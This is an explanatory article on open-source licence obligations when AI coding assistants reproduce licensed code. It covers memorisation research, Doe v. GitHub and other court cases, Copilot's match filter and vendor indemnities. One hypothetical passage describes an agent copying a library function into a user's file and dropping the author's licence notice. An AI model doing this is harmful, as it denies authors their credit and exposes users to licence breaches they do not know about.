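# How coding assistants should handle licences and attribution in the code they write

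## What open-source licences require and how licensed code reaches an assistant's output

AI coding assistants write code for users, from the rest of a half-typed line to a whole application. Their language models were trained on very large collections of code, much of it public and under open-source licences. An open-source licence gives anyone permission to use, change and share the code on conditions set by the copyright holder. Sometimes an assistant's output is identical or nearly identical to some of that published code. The matching code usually comes without the author's name or the licence text, so whoever puts it into a product may break the licence's conditions without knowing them. How the assistant should handle a match depends on those conditions and on how the code got into its output.

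### One function under the MIT licence

Suppose a developer called Ana Ruiz writes a small helper that turns a byte count into readable text and publishes it under the MIT licence.

```python
# Copyright (c) 2024 Ana Ruiz
def human_size(n):
    for unit in ("B", "KB", "MB", "GB"):
        if n < 1024:
            return f"{n:.1f} {unit}"
        n /= 1024
    return f"{n:.1f} TB"
```

The licence is 171 words long by the count in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). Its text, published as *The MIT License* by the Open Source Initiative (the body that reviews and approves open-source licences), lets anyone use, change, distribute and sell the software without paying for permission. The condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". So a company can paste `human_size` into a commercial program, keep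 that program's source secret and pay Ruiz nothing, but it has to include her copyright line and the text of the licence. A comment reading "adapted from Ana Ruiz" is not enough. The version in SPDX's *MIT License*, part of a catalogue of standard licence texts, has a few extra words that extend the condition to the warranty disclaimer, so a careful copier keeps the whole text.

Ruiz chose the MIT licence, which is permissive but still requires people who copy the code to preserve the notices. An author who doesn't care about credit can instead choose *MIT No Attribution*, an unconditional variant that removes this requirement.

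The licence doesn't define "substantial portions", so it is less clear how much copying triggers the condition. If Ruiz published `human_size` by itself, anyone who copies it copies the entire work. If it is one of four hundred functions in a library, people could argue either way about whether it is a substantial portion.

### The same function under other terms

The table keeps the function fixed and changes only the terms.

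| Terms | When the conditions start | What a person who ships the function must do | Can the rest of the program stay closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | With any copy or substantial portion | Keep the copyright line and licence text | Yes |
| Apache-2.0 | On distribution | Pass on the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files, carry over credits from any NOTICE file | Yes |
| LGPL-3.0 | On distribution | Say that the program uses the library, include the licence texts, let users swap in a modified library | Yes, if the program only uses the library's interface |
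| GPL-3.0 | On distribution | Put the whole work under the GPL, mark and date changes, supply the source code | No |
| No licence | Immediately | Get the author's permission | Whatever the author agrees to |

Apache-2.0 is also permissive but has more conditions than MIT. Under section 4 of the text in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, anyone who edits Ruiz's file and distributes the result must add a prominent notice to that file saying they changed it, which MIT doesn't require. Some projects list credits in a plain text file called NOTICE. Anyone who distributes the code must include those credits, except any that don't concern the part they took. The licence also grants patent rights, and withdraws them from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent.

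Copyleft licences such as the GPL have a different purpose. Robertson (2026), in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?*, traces the split between the two families to one question: what must you do when you share your changed copy? A permissive licence mostly calls for credit. The GPL calls for the same freedoms to go to the next person. If a company ships a program with a GPL version of `human_size` built into it, section 5 of the GPL requires the company to license "the entire work, as a whole" on GPL terms, and section 6 requires it to make the source code available with any compiled copy. Seven lines can therefore raise a question about a million. (The GPL does not spread to separate, independent programs that merely share a disk with the GPL one.)

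Nearly all of these requirements apply only when someone passes the software to others. The GPL calls this "conveying", which covers any act that lets other parties make or receive copies. SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v3.0 only* also reproduces the GPL, which allows people to make and run covered works "without conditions" if they do not convey them. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* counts sharing with "no one" among the freedoms the licence protects. A company can use GPL code in an internal billing script, or give it to a contractor who works on it exclusively for the company, without publishing anything. Letting customers use a program through a website does not count as conveying either, although the Affero GPL, a related licence, extends the duty to provide source code to that case. The same suggestion from an assistant can therefore be harmless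 in a private script and a problem if somebody distributes the script a year later, and the assistant rarely knows whether that will happen.

The LGPL is the GPL with extra permissions, designed for libraries. A closed program may use an LGPL library as long as users can modify the library and run the program with their modified version. But that permission covers programs that use the library's interface and are "not otherwise based on the Library". If an assistant writes the body of `human_size` into the user's file, the program contains the library's code, and the extra permissions no longer clearly apply. The LGPL makes a small allowance for compiled programs that include inline functions of ten lines or fewer from a library's header files, but this does not cover copied source code in general. When an assistant copies code this way, it is safer to treat the LGPL as close to the GPL.

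Code with no licence is the most restricted. Copyright arises automatically, so by default only the author may copy, distribute or modify the code, according to *No License*, a page on the licence-choosing site that GitHub created. People who publish code on GitHub, the largest host of public code, agree to let others view their repositories and "fork" them (copy them within the site), but this doesn't give others permission to use the code in a product. Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source* applies this restriction to "any part" of a public project. In Go Make Things' *copyright code and open source*, a web developer says he puts the MIT licence on even absurdly simple helper functions because readers at companies and agencies couldn't lawfully use them otherwise.

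### Memory, context and coincidence

Output can come to resemble licensed code in three ways, and they call for different handling.

The model may have memorised the code and be able to reproduce it without having it in view. In the best-known case, in July 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher got GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, to produce the fast inverse square root function from the game Quake, whose source code is under version 2 of the GPL. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) recounts that the output contained the whole function, including its comments. The comments suggest that the model had memorised the code, because they do nothing when the program runs and nobody solving the same problem independently would write the same ones.

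Code can also reach the output without memorisation, from the context, which is the text available to the model while it writes. An agent, meaning an assistant that reads files and edits a codebase by itself, might open a third-party library in the user's project to see how it formats file sizes, then write a near-copy into the user's own module. GitHub, announcing a later Copilot feature, described suggestions as "heavily biased toward the prompt". That bias makes an assistant useful in an existing project, but it also makes copying from open files likely. In these cases the provenance, the record of where the code came from and on what terms, is easy to find. The file is open, and the licence is probably at the top of it or in a nearby folder, so an assistant has much less excuse for dropping the notice.

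The remaining possibility is that the assistant wrote the obvious solution. If ten programmers had to format a byte count, several would probably write something very like Ruiz's loop without having seen it.

Code that a model has memorised can look identical to code that matches its training data by coincidence. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing a target model, trained on a particular set of functions, with a reference version of the same model, usually a snapshot from before that training. They prompted both with a function's opening line and some of the code before it, then looked for functions that only the target reproduced. On one set of Python functions, the largest model they tested reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, but its reference version reproduced 1.2%, and only 0.5% counted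 as memorised from that training set. Across all the models and languages tested, the memorised share was between 0.3% and 1.0%.

So a good deal of apparent copying is code the model would have written anyway. It is harder to tell how much of that code was written independently, since the reference model may have learned near-identical code earlier in its training. Meeus and colleagues also found that target models reproduced the behaviour of a further 0.3–3.4% of functions in restructured code that a text comparison would miss. A user looking at a single suggestion has no reference model to compare it with.

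Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, tested agents in a way closer to how people now use them. They gave agents running on thirteen models a written specification and an empty workspace with no internet access, and asked for a complete program. Each of the 186 specifications described software that already existed in a public repository, so the researchers could measure what share of the 12-token sequences in the generated code (a token here is roughly a word or symbol) also appeared in the original. Because the agents could not access the original, a high share could not have come from the context.

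Claude Fable 5's overlap exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and 75% on 13, with a maximum of 98%. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% on 25 and 24 tasks. Eight of the thirteen models never exceeded 50%. All thirteen worked from the same specifications, so shared names and obvious solutions can't explain such a wide gap, and memorised code is a much more likely explanation. High overlap doesn't seem to be necessary for strong performance, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61% of the tasks against Fable 5's 65%, and its highest overlap on any task was 14%. For the three Claude models with the most overlap, the success rate on high-overlap tasks ranged from about the same as on other tasks to ten percentage points higher. The overlap figures come from one run per model, so the exact counts could change.

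### Repetition and empty files

GitHub (2021), a study of an internal Copilot trial, offered an early explanation of why some code reappears whole in an assistant's output when most does not. The study is dated, but it still explains the mechanism well.

Nearly 300 employees had used the tool in their daily work. The study covered 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 "user weeks" (one person using Copilot on Python in one calendar week). An automatic filter kept the 473 that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Punctuation counted as words but spacing didn't, so 60 words came to about six lines. The engineer running the study removed near-repeats, which left 185, then sorted these by hand and set aside 144: long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and routine ways of doing common things. GitHub called the remaining 41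 "recitations", which works out to about one every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

The hand-sorting was an attempt to separate memorised code from coincidental matches, and GitHub published the data so that others could sort it differently. Two patterns still stood out.

One was repetition. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. Copilot's training had used each file only once, so the repetition came from people copying code between projects. The extreme case was the text of the GPL, which Copilot offered as the start of an empty file and which had occurred more than 700,000 times in training. (A licence text that an assistant produces from memory is not evidence that the licence applies to the code below it.) In later Python data from Meeus and colleagues, functions that the model reproduced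 nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 close textual duplicates in the training data, against 0.2 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also found that models were more likely to memorise snippets that were frequent or simple.

Recitations also clustered at the beginnings of files, where there was little surrounding code. A model predicts what comes next from what is already there. The user's own names and structures make the most likely continuation specific to that file, and without them it may be whatever followed most often in training. GitHub later reported that matches made up less than one percent of suggestions but were far more common in empty or nearly empty files.

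The rate of one in ten weeks should not be applied to coding assistants after 2021. The testers were GitHub and Microsoft developers, the study covered only Python, and GitHub soon changed Copilot to require some existing content in a file before making suggestions. An agent that builds a whole program is a different tool, and it often starts from an empty folder, the setting in which Ding and colleagues found their high overlaps.

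The passages an assistant is most likely to reproduce exist in hundreds of copies, often under conflicting licences, so the code that most needs credit can be the hardest to credit. GitHub concluded in 2021 that the tool should show users where a recited passage came from and let them decide whether to credit it or remove it.

### Crediting an author and disclosing an AI

"Attribution" has two meanings in discussions of AI-written code. In licences, it means keeping the original author's copyright notice and licence text with the copied code. People also use it to mean stating that an AI helped, but "disclosure" is a clearer word for that. Robertson's article has an example in a picture caption: "Illustration made with ChatGPT at my direction." A note in a project's change history that an assistant wrote the code is also disclosure.

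An "AI-generated" label and a licence notice cannot replace each other. If an assistant reproduces `human_size` and the user labels it "AI-generated", Ruiz still has no credit and the MIT condition remains unmet. The label may make things worse, since a later reader will assume there is no human author to look for. Keeping Ruiz's notice, in turn, doesn't disclose that an assistant inserted her code. Apache-2.0's notice of changes differs from both, because it records that the person or company relying on the licence changed a file, whatever tool they used.

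### From a match to a record

The work has five steps for an assistant or the people who configure one. Each step depends on the one before it, and a tool that skips ahead tends to make predictable mistakes, such as crediting the first repository a search returns.

1. Detect the match. For memorised code this means comparing the output with an index of public code. For code from the context, it means comparing it with the files the agent has opened.
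2. Find the source. A file in the user's project may carry its own notice. A passage with three hundred copies online needs someone to work out which came first, and under what licence.
3. Judge whether it matters. A byte-formatting loop that anyone might write is a weak case. Forty lines with the original author's comments are a strong one, and more pressing if the licence is the GPL and the user plans to ship a closed product.
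4. Respond. The assistant can add the notice, warn the user, decline to supply the code, or write something different.
5. Record what happened: the source, the licence, and the choice the user or the assistant made. Whoever prepares the program for release may have no other way of knowing that seven of its lines came from Ana Ruiz.

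## When a match creates a legal duty, and for whom

An open-source licence grants permission, so its conditions matter to people who need that permission. Someone who copies a protected part of Ana Ruiz's code needs it. If they leave out her notice, they have gone beyond what she allowed, and she can sue for copyright infringement. A US appeals court accepted that reasoning in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways. Someone who writes the same loop independently, or takes only the parts of her code that copyright doesn't protect, doesn't need her permission.

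Under copyright law, a match creates a duty only if someone copied the code and the copied part was protected. Both questions are harder to settle for code than for a song, because a program's function determines much of how it is written.

### Expression, ideas and proof of copying

Copyright covers the particular way a programmer expressed a solution. US law does not protect ideas, processes or methods of operation, however much work they took. If there are only one or two sensible ways to write something, courts decline to protect the text, because that would amount to protecting the idea. The EU's Software Directive sets similar limits. In SAS Institute v. World Programming (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a program's functionality, programming language and file formats are not protected under it.

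US courts rarely see direct proof of copying, so they let the owner show instead that the other side had access to the work and that the two works are similar enough to suggest copying. If the works are so alike that independent creation is ruled out, which lawyers call striking similarity, the owner can prove copying without separate evidence of access. Researchers have tried to measure striking similarity for use in audits. However the owner proves copying, they must also show that the works are substantially similar in their protected parts.

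For a human copier, access usually means a reasonable chance to have seen the work. An assistant's user may never have visited Ruiz's repository, even though the model was trained on it. A court would probably accept training as access, but Ruiz would first have to find out what the training data contained. Access is much easier to prove if an agent opened her file, because the session log may record it.

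The Quake function that Copilot reproduced with its comments might count as strikingly similar, but a byte-formatting loop would not. Independent creation is a complete defence, so the overlap that Meeus and colleagues found between target and reference models matters legally, although it doesn't prove independent creation.

A user who ships a function that the assistant memorised can infringe copyright even without knowing where the code came from. In the US, this ignorance may reduce the damages.

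### One function under the Altai test

Computer Associates v. Altai (1992) gave US courts their best-known method for deciding which parts of a program copyright protects. A programmer had left Computer Associates for Altai, taken source code and used it for about 30% of a new Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite those parts. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the version with the copied code, but the rewritten version did not infringe.

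The appeals court's test has three steps, called abstraction, filtration and comparison. A court first breaks the original program into levels, from its general purpose down to its text. It then removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level: ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or by outside requirements, and material in the public domain. Finally, it looks for copying in what remains.

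Suppose an assistant produces Ruiz's `human_size` exactly, without her notice.

| Level | What Ruiz's function contains | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Turning a byte count into readable text | Removed as an idea |
| Method | Dividing by 1,024 until the number is small enough, then adding a unit | Removed as a process |
| Structure | A loop over the units, an early return, a last case for terabytes | Mostly removed as an efficient and common arrangement |
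| Fixed details | The unit names and the number 1,024 | Removed as convention |
| Text | The function's name, one decimal place, the exact wording | Very little remains |

The comparison would have almost nothing to work on, so Ruiz would probably lose even though every character matches. Now suppose she had written this for a parish newsletter:

```python
# Nobody in the parish office knows what a megabyte is.
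def human_size(n):
    if n < 40_000:
        return "a postcard"
    if n < 900_000:
        return "a fat letter"
    if n < 30_000_000:
        return "a parcel, mind your back"
    return "ring Ana first"
```

Filtration still removes the idea of describing file sizes in everyday terms and the chain of `if` statements. The comment, the labels and perhaps the selection of cut-off points remain, because the task dictated none of them. A judge might still think what remains is too slight to protect, but Ruiz would have an arguable claim. If an assistant produced this version from memory, the match would also be hard to explain as coincidence.

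Even a short match can infringe copyright, though the damages may be very small. Oracle's case against Google over the Android operating system partly concerned `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function that checks whether positions fall inside a list. Google argued that nine lines among millions were too trivial to matter, but a jury found infringement in 2012, and the finding survived an appeal. The companies agreed on zero damages for those lines.

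Courts also use different tests for similarity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has its own two-part test, though it too filters out unprotected elements.

### Doe v. GitHub: the claim

The most important US case on AI-written code so far didn't apply any of these tests. In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model that Copilot ran on. They had published code on GitHub under various licences and alleged that the tools could reproduce it without the names, notices and licence terms.

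Their central claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. It prohibits people from intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and the terms of use. The person must also know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement. Section 1202 appealed to open-source authors because it provides for damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and because most courts don't require the author to register the work first, as US authors must before an ordinary infringement suit.

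The judge narrowed the case in stages. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that in May 2023 he dismissed most of the claims outside the core of the case, including fraud and interference with contracts. A January 2024 order of the Northern District of California (2024) describes one of the programmers' examples. Given the first test from a file by "Doe 5" and the name of the second, Copilot allegedly reproduced the second test verbatim. This is good evidence of memorisation but weaker evidence that strangers would receive the code by accident, since the prompt was Doe 5's own work.

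In mid-2024 Judge Jon Tigar again dismissed the section 1202(b) claims. He held that the section applies only to identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports. The breach of contract claims survived. He then let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was finished. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists the question on appeal as whether the section has an "identicality" requirement.

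### Leaving a notice out and taking it off

The programmers argued in *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) that section 1202(b) does not require an identical copy, based on the statute's text, context and purpose. The practical worry is that anyone could otherwise strip a notice and escape liability by making a small edit, such as changing a variable name. At the hearing in February 2026, their lawyer Jesse Panuccio said that copying the code and stripping its copyright information broke the law, according to a news report quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). The programmers claimed that the stripping happened both when the companies trained the models and when the tools delivered code to users.

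The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and two other publishing groups filed a brief supporting the programmers. They had an interest in the outcome because the same section protects the byline on an article and the copyright page of a book. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a *Stanford Law Review* note from before the ruling, also read the provision broadly, as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its copyright information with it.

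GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI replied that the argument about identical copies missed the point. They argued that someone must remove or alter information on an existing work, and that nothing has been removed from new code that never carried a notice. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two digital rights groups that supported the companies, defended the identical-copy rule because it ties section 1202 to actual infringement and limits abusive claims. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, similarly says a broader reading would have made every output that resembled existing code a possible lawsuit, affecting ordinary people who adapt or share material as well as AI companies.

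Both sides explained the law's purpose reasonably, but they disagreed about whether leaving out a notice counts as removing it. Photocopying a poem with the poet's name masked is clearly removal. It is harder to call it removal when someone recites the poem from memory without naming the poet, even if they get every word right.

### The decision of 16 September 2026

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled unanimously for the companies (Miller, 2026). The court first found that the programmers had standing, meaning an injury real enough to bring the case, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code.

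The programmers lost on the statute. Judge Miller said their own allegations showed that the tools "create new works that never contained that information". The programmers had to allege that someone removed or altered the information on a copy of an existing work, and pointing to similar code with no notice wasn't enough. Judge Tigar's ruling depended instead on how closely the output matched. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, even the complaint's "essentially verbatim" examples didn't show removal.

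The court did not consider the claim that the companies had stripped notices while preparing the training data. It treated this "input" theory as forfeited because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Two contract claims remain before the district court, one of them about the open-source licences.

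Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the result a big win for internet users and programmers. The court didn't decide whether AI training is lawful, so CCIA goes too far in crediting it with saving AI training. CCIA itself accepts that AI-written code can still infringe copyright, and that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

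### What the ruling leaves undecided

The largest gap in *Doe v. GitHub* is ordinary copyright infringement. None of the three claims remaining on appeal alleged infringement, so the court had no reason to consider whether a reproduced function was protected or whether Copilot's output copied it. If a company ships forty distinctive lines of somebody's GPL code, the case gives it no defence to an infringement suit.

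The September ruling may not cover agents either, and a vendor would be unwise to assume that it does. It concerned tools that, by the programmers' own account, predicted the most likely continuation of a prompt. An agent can open a file with Ruiz's notice at the top and copy the function into another file without the notice. That looks much more like removing information from an existing copy, though the programmers would still have to prove intent and knowledge, which is difficult when software did the copying.

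Courts elsewhere in the US can also disagree with the Ninth Circuit. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York let claims against OpenAI go forward over infringing outputs and intentional removal of copyright information. The judge ruled only on the pleadings, finding that the claims were tenable (Barry Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025).

How section 1202 relates to fair use, the US defence for certain unlicensed uses, isn't settled either. Bersh treats the section as broader than infringement law and without a fair use defence. But in Kadrey v. Meta, a case brought by novelists and other authors, the Northern District of California reasoned that Meta's copying for training was fair use, so there was no infringement that removing copyright information could conceal. The plaintiffs have since asked the judge for permission to appeal his fair use decision,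 according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Anthropic cited *Doe v. GitHub* one day after it came out, in music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) describes the dispute. The publishers say Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics by copying them in training and in Claude's output. Unlike the programmers in *Doe*, they have directly asked a court to decide whether output infringes. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 21 October 2026, and as of mid-October she had not ruled on any of it.

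### GEMA v. OpenAI and the EU code

A German court has already decided a similar dispute about lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs after ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely for GEMA.

The court found that both the outputs and the models reproduced the lyrics. The models did so because the lyrics were fixed in their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could be retrieved from them. The judges compared the outputs with the originals and ruled out chance, given how long and distinctive the texts were. This reasoning is close to the American idea of striking similarity.

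OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. It also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies made while preparing training data, but held that it doesn't cover memorisation, which goes beyond analysis and interferes with the owner's ability to exploit the work.

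OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The court disagreed and held OpenAI liable, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models. The case might be different if a user pasted in half a file to get the model to reproduce the rest.

The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps, so anyone relying on the ruling should check whether a higher court has changed it. The case also concerned song lyrics, where nearly every line is a free choice. A German court would still have to decide whether a short function contains enough of its author's own creativity to be protected. With open-source code, a vendor could also argue that the licence permits copying, and the dispute would then be about the missing notice.

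The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that requirement. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for models released under an open-source licence, state in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. These commitments apply whether a provider builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else.

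The code doesn't specify which safeguard to use. Blocking matches is an obvious option. Supplying the notice and licence text with a match could plausibly work too, since a copy of MIT-licensed code that keeps its notice doesn't infringe.

### Is memorised code already a copy?

The Munich ruling takes a position on whether a memorised passage inside a model is a copy, a disputed question that matters a great deal to companies that release models. If it is a copy, the maker may infringe before anybody types a prompt. Whoever publishes the model's weights may then be distributing thousands of fragments of licensed code without their notices, and filtering the output wouldn't prevent that. If memorisation by itself isn't copying, the passage creates no liability until the model outputs it.

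The case for saying that a model contains a copy of a work relies on an old, broad definition. US law counts something as a copy if a work is fixed in it and people can perceive or reproduce the work from it, "directly or with the aid of a machine". A compressed audio file can therefore be a copy of a song, even though people need a machine to hear it. *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, argues that if someone can get a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work out of a model, the model contains a copy of that part. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a 2025 report, saying that the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression.

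Opponents object that a model holds statistical relationships rather than a stored file, and that the passage appears only in response to the right prompt, which is sometimes largely responsible for the output. The High Court in London came closer to this view in Getty Images v. Stability AI, a week before the Munich ruling. It held that an image model which doesn't store or reproduce the works it learned from is not an "infringing copy" of them under UK law. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich case involved memorised lyrics, while the London judge found that the model in her case stored no copies.

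The argument that a memorised passage is a copy seems stronger when the passage is long, distinctive and easy to extract, and it gets weaker as the prompt gets longer. Neither side's theory makes the whole model a copy of everything in its training data. But even the small memorised shares that Meeus and colleagues measured can amount to many functions when the training set is very large.

### User, employer and tool maker

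When a finished product contains a matching function, the company that ships it usually faces the most legal risk, because it makes and distributes the copies and is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. A freelancer or hobbyist who publishes the code carries the same risk personally. The employee who accepted the assistant's suggestion can in principle be liable too, but a copyright owner will usually prefer to sue the employer, which has the money and controls the product.

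The tool maker's position is less certain. A court could treat the vendor as the party that made the copy, as the Munich court did. In its case against the music publishers, Anthropic argues that users supply the deliberate act behind any lyric that Claude produces. If it wins on that point, more of the risk would fall on users. A court could also hold the vendor responsible for helping its users infringe, but the US Supreme Court narrowed that form of liability in March 2026 in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports GitHub's view that, under the decision, a provider isn't liable for its users' infringement unless it intended to contribute to it. The decision may not apply in the same way to coding assistants, because they write the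 code themselves rather than only carrying their users' files.

Many matches will never lead to a lawsuit, because the author doesn't know about them or can't afford to sue. A company may have to deal with a match before any lawsuit, when a buyer or a large customer has the company's code scanned and asks where certain files came from.

### What vendors' indemnities cover

Vendors have tried to reassure business customers with indemnities, which are promises to defend a customer against copyright claims over the tool's output and to pay the resulting costs. Several of these indemnities apply only if the customer uses the filter. GitHub's 2023 terms for Copilot excluded customers who hadn't enabled all the available filtering features or didn't follow reasonable review practices, as well as claims about code that differed from the original suggestion. OpenAI's and Google's terms have excluded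 customers who disable or ignore filters and citations.

Microsoft has let customers who build code-generating products on its Azure service either block matches with protected code, or have the system label them and then comply with any licence the label cites. The second option suits a team that is happy to use open-source code on its licence terms. It also makes compliance with the licence a condition of the insurance, so a developer who ignores the label may lose both the right to use the code and the insurance.

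Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in 2025, didn't mention a duplicate-detection filter. Their indemnity excluded outputs that the customer had modified or combined with other technology, and uses that the customer knew or should have known were infringing. Those exclusions could matter a lot for software, since developers edit almost everything an assistant writes and combine all of it with other code. Warnings also matter under the knowledge exclusion, because once an assistant has told a user that forty lines match a GPL project, the user can't easily claim ignorance.

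Indemnity terms change often, and free or individual plans may offer no protection, so a company has to read its own contract. An indemnity also doesn't grant permission to use the code. If a court orders the company to stop shipping the product, a payment from the vendor won't reinstate Ruiz's licence.

### Licensing code that an AI wrote

Only someone who holds rights in code can license it. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright doesn't protect material generated entirely by AI, and that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author. People can still own what they contribute, such as code they wrote, substantial edits, or a creative selection and arrangement. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

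Suppose a developer asks an agent for a complete library, changes nothing and publishes it under the GPL. The GPL's copyleft terms depend on copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in the code, the developer can't enforce those terms, and a competitor can probably put the code in a closed product without supplying the source. A developer who chose a permissive licence would lose less, because it requires little more than keeping the notice. A typical project mixes human and generated code, which makes it hard to say how much of it the licence covers. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies have responded by documenting what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

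None of this affects rights that already exist. If the agent's library includes the parish newsletter version of `human_size`, Ruiz still owns whatever was protected in it, and the developer can't relicense her part by generating it again. Whether a thorough AI rewrite is still bound by the original licence is a separate question, raised publicly by the dispute over the Python library chardet. Many tools will also put a copyright line with the user's name at the top of a new file if asked. If the file contains a passage copied from Ruiz, that line falsely claims ownership of the passage and directs readers to the wrong person for permission.

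## Detecting a match while the code is being written

Nobody can keep Ana Ruiz's notice with her code unless they know the code is hers, and this is easiest to find out before the code goes into a file. Several assistants therefore run a duplicate-detection filter, which compares their output with an index of public code. GitHub Copilot's filter is probably the best known.

### How Copilot checks a suggestion

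GitHub added the filter in June 2022. At first it simply let developers block suggestions that matched public code for 150 characters or more, not counting whitespace, as GitHub's *Preview* describes. The current version works like this:

1. The model writes a suggestion.
2. Copilot takes the suggestion with some of the code around it, about 150 characters, and searches an index of all the public repositories on GitHub.com.
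3. If the search finds nothing, the user gets the suggestion as usual.
4. If the search finds a match, a setting decides what happens. On "Block", Copilot discards the suggestion. On "Allow", it supplies the suggestion with a code reference, which lists the files containing matching code and the licence of each, if GitHub found one.

The search has to be quick because a developer is waiting for it. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files. Checking the surrounding code as well matters because many completions are only a line or two long. If a developer accepts a familiar function one line at a time, no single line is long enough to match, but the last line together with the lines above it may be. In its 2021 trial, GitHub also counted overlap with code already in the file, because Copilot might have written that code too.

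People who get Copilot through their employer can't choose between Block and Allow, because GitHub applies the organisation's setting. On Allow, the reference can be easy to miss. When a suggestion appears as the developer types, Copilot logs the reference only after the developer accepts the suggestion. To see it in Visual Studio Code, the developer has to open the output panel and pick the right log from a menu. Copilot Chat puts a line about similar code next to its answer, with a link to the details.

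GitHub documents several gaps in Copilot's matching. Copilot doesn't check code that the developer wrote or suggestions that the developer has altered. The index leaves out private repositories and everything hosted outside GitHub, so a function from a textbook or a company's own website won't match unless somebody has also put it in a public GitHub repository. GitHub refreshes the index every few months. Between refreshes, the filter can miss new code and return links to files that their owners have since moved or deleted.

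The length rule also leaves a less obvious gap, because a minimum length keeps out trivial matches but is a poor guide to whether the matching code is protected. Not counting whitespace, Ruiz's ordinary `human_size` has 103 characters, so under the 2022 rule it would pass unnoticed unless the code next to it also matched. The parish newsletter version, which gives her a much better copyright claim, has 138 characters, or 183 with its opening comment. An assistant that reproduced the function without the comment would stay below the minimum.

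### What "less than one percent" means

GitHub tells users that matches typically occur in less than one percent of Copilot's suggestions. When GitHub announced code references in 2023, it attributed the figure to its own earlier research. The automatic filter in the 2021 trial had flagged about 0.1% of suggestions.

Even a low match rate can produce regular matches, because an assistant makes so many suggestions. Testers in the trial each received about 1,150 Python suggestions per week. A rate of 0.1% would therefore mean roughly one match a week, and a rate just under 1% would mean about eleven. GitHub expected only about 17% of the filter's matches to be real recitations.

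The figure doesn't apply to agents, because it is a share of suggestions, many of them short, and an agent might write a whole program as a single very long output.

### FizzBuzz under the GPL

GitHub recommends using FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, to check that code references are working. The developer creates a file called `fizz-buzz.js`, types `function fizzBuzz()` and a space, accepts Copilot's suggestion, and looks in the log.

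GitHub's sample log entry for this test lists two matches. One is in a repository where GitHub found no licence (marked "NOASSERTION" in the log), and the other is in a collection of programming exercises under GPL-3.0. A second sample, from a different editor, lists a FizzBuzz file under the MIT licence and one with an unknown licence.

The matching text is very weak evidence of copying. GitHub chose FizzBuzz because so many people have written it in the same way, and the owner of the exercise collection has no claim on a loop that the task largely determines. An assistant that took the first entry at face value might wrongly warn the user that their company now has to publish its source code.

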